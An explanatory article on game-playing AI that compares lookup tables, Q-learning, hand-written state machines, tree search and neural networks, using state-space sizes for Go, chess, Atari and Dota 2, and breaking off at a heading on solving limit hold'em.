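# Why Games with Very Large Search Spaces Are Played with Deep Reinforcement Learning Rather than Tables or State Machines

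## Positions, strategies and the ways a program can store them

In deep reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to act by trial and reward and stores what it learns in a multi-layer neural network. Its best-known successes are in games. The program AlphaGo beat a world-champion Go player in 2016. In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five won both its games against the reigning world champions of the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the slightly restricted version they played. Other game programs store their strategy in a form that a person can read, such as a table of positions or a set of hand-written rules. Comparing these forms requires a common description of what a game is and what a strategy consists of.

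### A game as a sequence of decisions

For each player, a game is a sequence of decisions. At each decision the game is in some state, a description of the situation complete enough that, together with the rules, it determines what can happen next. In a board game the state is the position. A state sometimes includes information that isn't visible on the board. A chess position includes whether each side may still castle, and a Go position includes enough of the past to enforce the rule against repetition. The player chooses an action the rules allow, and the game moves to a new state. An opponent's reply or a roll of the dice is treated as part of the change from the state at one of the player's decisions to the state at the next.

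Over the course of a game, the player receives rewards, each a single number. For chess or Go, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The program's designer sets the rewards, and a careless choice can define the wrong goal. For example, a chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Designers still sometimes add intermediate rewards, because a win comes too late to give much guidance about early moves. Berner and colleagues wanted to maximize the chance of winning at Dota 2, but they also rewarded events such as collecting resources and found these extra rewards important for training.

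A policy, the technical counterpart of what players call a strategy, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. The value of a state is the result or total reward a player can expect from there if play continues under a given policy. Value therefore depends on who is playing, and a theoretically won endgame has little value for someone who does not know how to win it. Value also differs from immediate reward. A queen sacrifice earns no immediate reward, but the position after it may have a very high value.

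Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players see the whole state. In poker, a game of imperfect information, each player holds cards that the others cannot see. A player in such a game has only an observation, the visible part of the state, and earlier observations matter because they carry clues about the rest. Berner and colleagues therefore define a policy for Dota 2 as a function from the whole history of observations to a probability for each action. Probabilities are also useful because an opponent can easily read a poker player who always bluffs with the same hands.

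Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy from the experience of acting and receiving rewards, and also the group of methods for solving it. The program isn't given the correct move for each position, as it would be in supervised learning (learning from examples with the right answers attached). The reward measures how well the program did, but it doesn't show which of, say, forty moves deserved the credit, or whether a different move would have done better. The program therefore has to sometimes try moves other than the one it currently rates highest, because otherwise it gathers no evidence about them. In a two-player game it also needs an opponent, which can be a person, another program or a copy of itself. Training against current or earlier copies of itself is called self-play.

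### Go, Atari games and Dota 2

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone or connected group with no empty point next to it comes off the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board. On a typical turn, a player has about 250 legal moves.

Atari games, such as *Pong* and *Breakout*, are games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The player uses a joystick and a single button, usually to get a high score. A learning program receives the screen as 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, 2023) give this format as an example of a large state space. One screen of *Pong* shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so programs commonly receive the last few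 screens together.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, who moves, attacks, uses special abilities and buys equipment with gold. The game runs in real time and lasts about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, so the game has imperfect information.

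The size of each of these games can be measured by its state space or its search space. The state space is the set of all states. The search space is the tree of all possible continuations, with a branch for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on to the end of the game. One state can appear at many places in the tree because different orders of moves lead to it. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), there are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to play the first three moves but only 252 positions after them, since the first player can make the same two marks in either order. After four moves, 3,024 sequences lead to 756 positions. The size of the state space limits methods that store something for every state, while the size of the tree limits methods that look ahead move by move.

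### A table, and how Q-learning fills it

The most direct way to store a strategy is a table with one entry per state. The entry can be an action, which makes the table a policy, or an estimate of the state's value. A program can use a table of values to choose a move by looking up every state it could reach next and choosing the move that leads to the best one. This works only if the program can predict which state each move leads to. A program that cannot can store a value for each pair of state and action instead. This value, usually written Q(s,a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and playing well from then on.

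Q-learning is a method for estimating these numbers from play. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, state it for a look-up table. After every move the program changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state in which the program moved, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the next state in which it has to decide. a′ stands for each action available in s′, and "max" picks the largest of their entries. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much the entry changes. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry.

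The target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of future reward. The bracketed expression is the target minus the old entry, so the rule moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards the target. Watkins and Dayan write the same rule as a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the old entry and α on the target.

A game on three squares in a row is small enough to follow by hand. A counter starts on square 1, and the player moves it left or right. Moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching square 3 ends the game with a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The table needs four entries, for two squares with two moves each, and all of them start at 0. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and suppose that in its first game the program happens to move right twice. The first move earns nothing and leads to a square whose entries are both 0, so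 Q(1,right) stays at 0. The second move earns 1 and ends the game, so no future reward enters the target:

Q(2,right) ← 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5

In a second game with the same moves, the first move leads to a square with a positive entry:

Q(1,right) ← 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

The entry for square 1 has risen because the neighbouring estimate had risen, even though no move from square 1 has ever earned a reward. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. If the program also moves right twice in the third game, the table changes as follows.

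| Entry | Start | After game 1 | After game 2 | After game 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(1,right) | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Q(2,right) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Q(1,left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Q(2,left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The last column assumes that the program keeps trying all four moves. The two lower entries stay at 0 until it tries moving left, because trying one move never directly changes the entry for another. The finished table is also a policy: on each square, the program takes the action with the larger number.

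### State machines

A hand-written state machine stores a strategy as a list of states, with instructions for each and rules for moving between them. A video game designer might give a castle guard the states "patrol", "chase" and "retreat". The guard patrols until an intruder comes into view, then chases the intruder, retreats if its health falls below a fifth, and resumes its patrol once it has recovered. The designer writes these states and rules, and none of them are learned. The designer also decides in advance which differences between positions matter, so each state covers many positions in the game. "Chase", for example, covers every arrangement of guard, intruder and castle in which the guard is healthy and an intruder is in view.

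A program can combine hand-written logic with a learned policy. In OpenAI Five, scripts set the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities, and controlled the courier that carries items to them. Berner and colleagues thought the system could eventually play better without these scripts, but it reached superhuman play before they had replaced the scripts.

Computer scientists call such a device a finite-state machine. Here, a "finite-state method" means one that explicitly lists its states and the transitions between them. The term needs this narrower meaning to distinguish one kind of program from another, because every digital game is finite in principle. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible configurations, and even a hero's location on the Dota 2 map, which looks continuous, is stored with a limited number of digits. Any game on a computer, together with the program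 that plays it, is therefore a finite-state machine in the mathematical sense, even if the program uses a neural network.

### Function approximators and neural networks

A function approximator uses a formula with adjustable parameters, rather than a list of states, to compute a value or a policy from a description of any state. Fern's lecture slides, *RL for Large State Spaces*, give a small example. A player walks on a grid with coordinates x and y from 0 to 6, loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 at a goal in the corner where x and y are both 0. A table would need 49 entries, but the formula V = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂y needs only three parameters. With θ₀ = 10 and θ₁ = θ₂ = −1, it gives the right value on every square, because x + y is the number of steps to the goal. If the goal moves to the middle of the grid, no choice of the three parameters gives the right value on every square. Fern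 fixes this by adding the distance to the new goal as another input. The accuracy of such a formula is therefore limited by the features chosen to describe the state.

Because all states share the parameters, learning about one state changes the estimates for others. Suppose all three parameters in the original grid start at 0, and the program learns that the square at x = 1, y = 2 has value 7. Fern's update rule adds to each parameter the learning rate times the error times the matching input. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ₀ and θ₁ become 0.7 and θ₂ becomes 1.4. The estimate for the visited square rises from 0 to 4.2. The estimate for its neighbour at x = 2, y = 2 rises to 4.9, closer to its true value of 6, although the program has never visited that square. This is an example of generalisation, which means producing useful output in states that did not occur in training. But the same update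 raises the estimate for the far corner at x = 6, y = 6 to 13.3, when its true value is −2, and only experience from other parts of the grid can correct that error.

A neural network is a function approximator made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function h to the sum. Ganapathi Subramanian writes this as z = h(wᵀx + b), where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights, b for the bias and z for the output. The first layer takes in a description of the state, such as the pixels of a screen, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. The middle layers can therefore compute features that nobody specified by hand. The last layer outputs a value, a Q value for each action or a probability for each action. A network with one large enough middle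 layer can approximate practically any function to any desired accuracy, although training may not find the weights that do it. In each gradient step of training, the program squares the difference between the network's output and a target to get an error, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. In Q-learning with a network, the target is still r + γ max Q(s′,a′), but the network computes the Q values. OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million parameters, and the program uses the same ones in every situation in a game of Dota 2.

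## What a table or state machine requires, and how far large games exceed it

### Storage and visits

A program that keeps its strategy in a table must store every entry and visit each one often enough for its value to become accurate. The three-square game has four entries, and a few dozen games are enough to fill them. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, so an ordinary computer can store and visit all of them in seconds.

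Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries in Q-learning converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards stay within fixed limits, the program tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. The rates used for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the entry can move as far as necessary from a bad starting value, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of chance dies out. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. A constant rate of 0.5 breaks the second. This does no harm in the three-square game, where nothing is random, but with random rewards the entry would keep jumping towards the latest result.

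Watkins and Dayan concede that trying every move in every state infinitely often is a strong condition. But they add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition when chance is involved, because a move that did badly in its first few trials may only have been unlucky. Their theorem also assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to another never change. An opponent who learns during training changes them, so the theorem doesn't directly cover self-play.

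### How many samples are enough

A guarantee about infinitely many visits gives no number for a finite training run. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, derived one for a program that has a simulator. The program can ask the simulator about any state and action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn with the correct probabilities. This is easier than learning from play, because the program doesn't first have to reach the state it wants to know about. Their method draws equally many samples for every pair of state and action, estimates the probabilities from the results, and calculates values for the estimated game. Leaving out a constant and a logarithm, the number of samples is

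|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions in each, so |S||A| is the number of entries in the table. γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many future moves matter: 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. ε (epsilon) is the largest error allowed in any entry, when every reward lies between 0 and 1. The logarithm contains the number of entries and δ (delta), the accepted probability that the method fails. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of moves that matter takes eight times as many. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 million samples per entry.

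Azar and colleagues also gave a lower bound of the same order, meaning that any method needs about that many samples on at least some problems of that size. In the difficult problems they built, the program usually stays in the same state from one move to the next, so a small error in the estimated chance of leaving builds up into a large error in the value. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) report gaps in the 2013 version of the lower-bound proof. They prove a replacement for methods that decide in advance how often to sample each entry, and they list a 2020 result with the same main factor for methods that decide as they go. The formula therefore still describes the best that any method can achieve in the worst case. Q-learning does somewhat worse, according to *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021).

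### The sizes of the games

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷² arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones has an empty point next to it. Tromp (2016), in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, found the exact number of legal positions, which has 171 digits and is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰, or 1.2% of all arrangements. His program filled the board point by point, because there were too many positions to list. It kept only the information that mattered at the edge of the filled part, so it could count partial boards with the same edge as a group. Even so, the calculation took more than 250,000 processor-hours. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which is roughly the number of positions on a 13-by-13 board (American Go E-Journal, 2016).

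Go has more states than board positions, because the rule against repetition can allow different moves on identical boards, depending on which positions came earlier in the game. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) uses a version of the rule that forbids repeating any earlier position.

Nobody has an exact count of chess positions, and Tromp told Motherboard in 2016 that nobody ever will. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *John Tromp* gives his upper bound of about 7.7 × 10⁴⁵ and his warning that it needs better documentation before others can check it. A common estimate is 10⁴⁴. The endgame tables that chess programs use cover only a small part of these positions, yet Gomboc and Shelton, in *Chess endgame compression via logic minimization*, report that the first tables for seven pieces took tens of tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). A game of chess starts with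 32 pieces. In the simple format that Gomboc and Shelton use, each further piece multiplies the number of rows by 64, one for each square it could stand on.

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, which can be set in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Its screen has 33,600 pixels, each with 128 possible colours, so a program that learns from the screen has about 10⁷⁰⁸⁰² possible inputs. Games reach only a tiny fraction of the memory settings, and nearly all of the possible pictures are noise that no game would show. But a table needs several visits to each entry, and a console running without a break for a year shows only about 1.9 billion frames.

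Berner and colleagues' Dota 2 program received about 16,000 numbers at each decision and chose from 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. It made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. If each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ combinations. Many of these can't occur, but many of the numbers can take far more than two values.

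| Game | What the number counts | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Legal positions | 5,478 |
| Go, 5 by 5 | Legal positions | 4.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Chess | Legal positions (estimate) | 10⁴⁴ |
| Go, 19 by 19 | Legal positions | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Atari 2600 | Settings of the working memory | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| Dota 2 | Combinations of inputs, with two values each | 10⁴⁸¹⁶ |
| Atari 2600 | Possible pictures on the screen | 10⁷⁰⁸⁰² |

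### How much of Go a training run can visit

Go involves no chance, so a single trial of a move shows where it leads. The program doesn't need 100 million samples per entry, but without some way of carrying knowledge from one position to another it does need at least one visit to each. Suppose it plays 50 million games of 200 moves and never sees the same position twice. It then visits 10¹⁰ positions, and its share of the total is

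10¹⁰ / (2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹

Faster computers would not change the conclusion. If every atom in the observable universe were a computer that had visited a billion new positions per second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴ of all positions. Even on a 5-by-5 board, the original 10¹⁰ visits would cover at most 2.4% of the positions.

A good player doesn't need to know every legal position, because sensible play would never produce most of them. This makes the task much smaller, but even if each player had only two sensible moves on every turn, a game of 150 moves could go in 2¹⁵⁰ ways, or about 10⁴⁵. Many of these sequences would lead to the same positions, but a program playing a new opponent would still soon reach a position that had not come up before. The table's entries for that position would all have their starting values, which would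 give no reason to prefer one move to another.

### Symmetry, hashing and grouping

A program can save space by storing only one position from each set of rotations and mirror images. A square board has eight such symmetries. Tromp (2016), in *Number of Go positions computed at last*, a mailing-list discussion, estimates that also combining positions that differ only by swapping black and white would leave about a sixteenth of the total. The colour swap is less useful in play because White usually receives extra points for moving second, so swapping the colours can change the winner. Using only the board's symmetries leaves about 2.6 × 10¹⁶⁹ positions, a number just one digit shorter than the original count.

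Hashing lets a program use a table smaller than the number of possible states. A formula maps each position to an address in a table of fixed size, and the program fills an address only when it reaches a position that belongs there. The program needs no space for positions it never sees, but it still has no information about them, so hashing reduces storage without reducing the number of positions the program must visit. Different positions can also have the same address. With a trillion addresses, each one would serve about 2 × 10¹⁵⁸ Go positions on average. The program can store the full position next to the value to tell them apart, but then it must discard one of them or find more space. It can also let them share a value, but the formula scatters positions almost at random, so the ones that share a value have nothing useful in common.

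Grouping similar states is more promising because it does reduce the number of visits. The designer decides which positions count as similar, and all positions in a group share one entry. In the three-square game, squares 1 and 2 could share their entries and the program would still learn to move right, because right is the best move on both. Groups that work this well are hard to find in Go. Suppose White has completely surrounded a large black group, and the only empty points next to the group are three in a row inside it. If Black plays on the middle point, two separate empty points remain. White can't fill either one, because a white stone there would have no empty point next to it and would capture nothing, so the black group is safe. If White plays on the middle point, Black can no longer make two separate spaces and loses the whole group. The two boards differ only in the colour of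 one stone, but this stone may decide the game. If they share an entry and the program meets them equally often, a win worth +1 and a loss worth −1 average out to 0, which is wrong for both.

Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem for Q-learning also doesn't apply to such a grouping, because it assumes a separate entry for every state and action. They note that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways.

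Gomboc and Shelton avoid these errors in chess endgames by merging rows of a table only when the rows have the same result. With a king and a bishop against a lone king, neither side can win, so the whole table shrinks to one row marked as a draw. For all six tables with two or three pieces, a first round of merging reduced 194,602 rows to 29,920. They had to know the results before they could decide which rows to merge, so their method shrinks a finished table but doesn't reduce the work of filling it in.

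### Why hand-written state machines fail against experts

A hand-written state machine takes this kind of grouping much further. The castle guard described earlier has three states, which take almost no memory to store. But each state has a single instruction for a huge number of situations, and the designer has to make sure that the instruction is good enough in all of them.

This is often possible against a scripted opponent. If the opponent always attacks along the same path and retreats at the same point, only a few situations occur, and the designer can test the response to each. Computer-controlled characters in many video games also don't need to play well, because a guard who behaves predictably can be more fun to play against than one who never makes a mistake.

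An expert player looks for situations in which a state machine's instruction is wrong. If the guard chases every intruder in view, one player can lure him away from the gate while another walks in. The designer can add a state for two intruders, but then the expert finds another weakness. Each new condition can also interact with the old ones, and 20 yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations. In Dota 2, if each of the ten heroes has four abilities that are either ready or not, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, without counting the heroes' positions. The designer would also have to know the right response to each combination, and strong players often can't put their judgement into rules. Scripts can still handle a limited part of a game, as they did for OpenAI Five's item purchases.

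### Why tree search worked in chess but not in Go

A program doesn't have to store a strategy if it can work out each move when it needs it. In a full-width search, the program follows every branch of the game tree to a chosen depth and scores the position at the end of each one. It then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move with the best score for their own side. This takes little storage because the program can discard each branch after scoring it.

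The time needed to search ahead grows very quickly with the number of turns. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn, so looking six turns ahead (three by each player) means examining about 1.8 billion positions. Go has about 250 moves per turn, so looking only four turns ahead means examining 3.9 billion. Chess programs also skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move, which can nearly double the depth if they examine the best moves first. The same technique works in Go but starts from a lower depth, so by examining roughly two billion positions, a program could look about twelve turns ahead in chess and fewer than eight in Go. Searching to the end of a typical game is infeasible in both, because 80 turns of chess have about 10¹²³ continuations and 150 turns of Go have about 10³⁶⁰.

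A search that stops before the end of the game depends on how accurately it scores positions. In chess, adding up the values of each side's pieces gives a useful first estimate. Players commonly count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and the side with the higher total usually has the better chances. Programmers could improve this estimate by adding terms for features such as king safety, and deep search corrected many of the remaining mistakes. A program of this type beat the world chess champion in 1997.

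No similar count works in Go. All stones are alike, and since the players take turns, both have placed almost the same number. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive and how much of the board it will help to surround, which can depend on events much later in the game. In a ladder, one player keeps leaving a group with only one empty point next to it, and the other keeps adding a stone to escape. The chase can run diagonally across the board for dozens of moves. The group gets away if it reaches a friendly stone, and otherwise it is captured at the edge. A search of eight turns stops long before either outcome, and counting the stones at that point doesn't show which will happen. The programs that eventually beat the best Go players kept the tree search but used neural networks to select promising moves and score positions.

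### What the sample bound implies

The lower bound on samples applies to the hardest problems of a given size. For any method, at least one problem with |S| states and |A| actions requires about as many samples as the formula gives. Suppose, for example, that one state has a slightly better action and that no other state gives a clue to where it is. No method can find this action reliably without testing nearly all the entries.

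The number of states alone doesn't determine how difficult a game is. If the grid in Fern's example were 10⁸⁵ squares on each side, it would have 10¹⁷⁰ squares, nearly as many as Go has legal positions, but the formula with three parameters would still give the correct value for every square. A program that knew the form of the formula could work out all three parameters from the values of three squares that do not lie on one line. When someone on the mailing list asked Tromp whether his count helped in judging how difficult Go is to solve, he said it didn't.

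*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers a program that has a simulator and only needs to find the best policy in a limited set. The number of samples it needs depends on the set's "spanning capacity", which is roughly how many different pairs of state and action the set's policies can collectively reach at one step of a game without chance. The number of states in the game doesn't enter the formula. If the set contains only two policies, the program can play both and compare the results, however large the game is. But both may be bad, and a set rich enough to contain an expert Go player may have an enormous spanning capacity.

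The bound therefore shows only that no method could learn Go from 10¹⁰ positions if every position were unrelated to the others. A method that succeeds must use patterns that many positions share. For example, a surrounded group with two separate empty points inside it is safe anywhere on the board.

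## Large games handled without deep learning

### An exact rule for Nim

In a few games, a single rule gives perfect play from every position. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,023 counters each, Nim has 1,024¹⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰¹ positions, far more than Go. Yet the complete strategy that the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901 fits in a few lines of code.

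The strategy uses an operation called XOR ("exclusive or"). The player writes the size of each heap in binary and looks at the columns of digits one by one. A column with an odd number of 1s gives a 1, and a column with an even number gives a 0. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 counters:

| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| XOR | 010 |

If the XOR is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3. This leaves 001, 100 and 101, and every column now has an even number of 1s.

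When the XOR is zero, any move by the opponent makes it nonzero, because taking counters changes at least one binary digit of one heap and leaves the other heaps alone. The first player can then always return it to zero. At least one heap has a 1 in the leftmost column that contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping that heap's digits in every column with an odd number of 1s gives a smaller number, and the player reduces the heap to that size. The XOR is also zero when no counters are left, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

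The rule works because the heaps don't affect one another. Each contributes one number, and a simple operation combines the numbers. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess or checkers, where a piece on one side of the board can affect play on the other.

### Proofs that skip most positions

A program can prove the result of a game without examining every position. Suppose a game lasts ten turns, with two possible moves on each, so there are 1,024 ways to play it. To prove that the first player can at least draw, the program needs only one good move on each of that player's five turns, but it must consider both moves on each of the opponent's five turns. That leaves 2⁵, or 32, lines of play. Proving that the second player can also draw takes another 32. In the best case, the work grows with the square root of the number of lines. A real search takes more work because it has to try some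 bad moves before finding good ones.

Such a proof covers less than a complete table would. A game is weakly solved if someone has determined its result under perfect play and found a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. It is strongly solved if the result and the best play are known for every position that can arise. (There is also an ultra-weak solution, which gives the result without a strategy. In the board game Hex, mathematicians can prove that the first player wins on a board of any size, but on large boards nobody knows how.)

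A group at the University of Alberta weakly solved checkers in 2007 and showed that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The group worked backwards from finished games to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached those known positions, examining roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game. The search was easier because checkers players must capture when they can, which removes pieces quickly and leaves only one legal move in many positions.

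Othello, in which players flip each other's discs on an 8-by-8 board, has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello Is Solved*, reported a proof that it is also a draw. He listed the 2,958,551 positions that can occur with 50 squares still empty and had an existing Othello program, Edax, predict the result of each. He then picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw. To check them, he used Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. All 2,587 predictions were correct. The search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or about one in every 6.6 billion of the game's positions. Much of the computing time went to positions where one side was clearly ahead. Takizawa suspects that Edax's estimates are poor in positions that seldom occur in real games but that a proof must still cover.

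His program never loses from the starting position, but if the opponent makes a mistake that turns a draw into a loss, the program may still only draw. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes an intermediate standard that covers such mistakes. A game is semi-strongly solved if the correct result is known for every position that can arise when at least one player always plays optimally, along with that player's best move. This excludes positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes.

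For Connect Four, Takizawa found that a semi-strong solution needs about 9,000 times fewer positions than a published strong one, although he used known results to put the best moves first. He also semi-strongly solved Othello on a 6-by-6 board. When he tried to list all the positions on that board, he ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

### Exact tables for chess endgames

Chess is too large for such a proof today, but its endgames fit in tables. A program builds these tables by working backwards from checkmates. It marks the positions from which a player can force checkmate, then the positions that lead to those, and so on. A capture leads to a table with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first. Promotion, in which a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, leads to a table with the same number of pieces but fewer pawns.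 Among tables with the same number of pieces, the program therefore builds those without pawns first, then those with one pawn, and so on.

Chess tablebases now have an exact entry for every position with up to seven pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports 423,836,835,667,331 different legal seven-piece positions and a total table size of 18.4 terabytes. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 1,034 moves, counting both players' moves, to force a winning capture. No person would find that sequence by general principles, and no search could try every branch that far ahead.

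With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables for a subset chosen so that a program could calculate it without the rest. Each position has a white pawn and a black pawn facing each other on the same file, so neither can promote until there is a capture. Any move that isn't a capture therefore leads to another position in the subset, and any capture leads to a position in the finished seven-piece tables. The subset has 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions, and its tables take up 63 tebibytes. It contains 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach, probably because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one often survives. Lichess doesn't expect full eight-piece tables any time soon.

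Tables like these work only for games in which pieces leave the board and don't return, as in checkers and chess. A search from the middle of such a game can then reach positions with known results. The tables can also be used to check a neural network's play against known results.

### Hand-built evaluation in chess and gin rummy

For the rest of a chess game, programs long relied on the deep search and hand-built scoring described earlier. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second on special chips, and its scoring formula used about 8,000 features, many of which its designers had chosen and weighted by hand. This approach works only in games where a rough score, such as the piece count in chess, is a useful guide.

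Programs mastered chess without deep learning, but they now play better with it. Programmers kept improving hand-written formulas for another two decades before the leading engines dropped them. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, the strongest free chess engine, added a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square in relation to the king. A typical move changes only two or three of these inputs, so the program adjusts the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them, which makes the network fast enough to score millions of positions a second. By 2024 the developers had removed the hand-written formula. The first such networks learned from positions that a search had already scored, which is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

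Hand-written rules still win in some settings. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, wrote a rule-based player for gin rummy, a card game in which each player tries to arrange ten cards into matching groups. Their program finds the arrangement with the fewest unmatched points. It takes the face-up card only if this lowers the total, discards the card that leaves the lowest total, and ends the round as soon as the rules allow. They then trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning in more than a hundred runs, and the best network won 34% of its games against the hand-written player.

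The result applies to small networks, and the final one has only 243,000 parameters. The hand-written player is far from perfect, since a search program that could see the opponent's cards beat it 85% of the time. But a program can quickly find the exact answer to the hardest calculation in gin rummy, which is how best to arrange ten cards. Simple rules were enough for the remaining decisions, at least against these opponents.

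### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker needs a different kind of table because players can't see their opponent's cards, so they can't look up the exact state. Each entry stands for an information set, which contains all the states that look the same to the player who has to act. These states have the same private cards for that player, the same shared cards and the same bets so far, but different cards in the opponent's hand. A strategy gives each action a probability in each information set.

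The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy averages at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result against the best possible counter-strategy falls below that value, so an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

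Comparing whole strategies is infeasible even in tiny games. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10⁸⁶ strategies that never randomise (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, avoids this problem by improving the strategy at each information set separately.

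Two copies of the program play each other over many rounds, starting with equal probabilities for all actions. After each round, the program calculates for every information set what each action would earn on average if both copies otherwise kept to their current strategies. It subtracts what the current mixture of actions earned. The difference is the regret for not choosing that action, which the program adds to the action's running total. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or with equal probabilities if no total is positive.

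The table follows one information set for two rounds with invented payoffs.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret (the mixture earned 1) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Regret (the mixture earned −1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total regret | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

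Raising did best in the first round, so the program always raised in the second. By then the other copy had changed its play, and raising lost money, so in the third round the program mixed calling and raising.

The full method also weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it. The regret is called counterfactual because of this hypothetical condition. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that, with these weights, a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. They also proved that the average regret after T rounds is at most a constant times 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. If both players' average regrets are below ε, their strategies averaged over all rounds are within 2ε of an equilibrium. The averaging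 matters because the strategies in single rounds can keep changing in response to each other, as in the table.

### Solving limit hold'em

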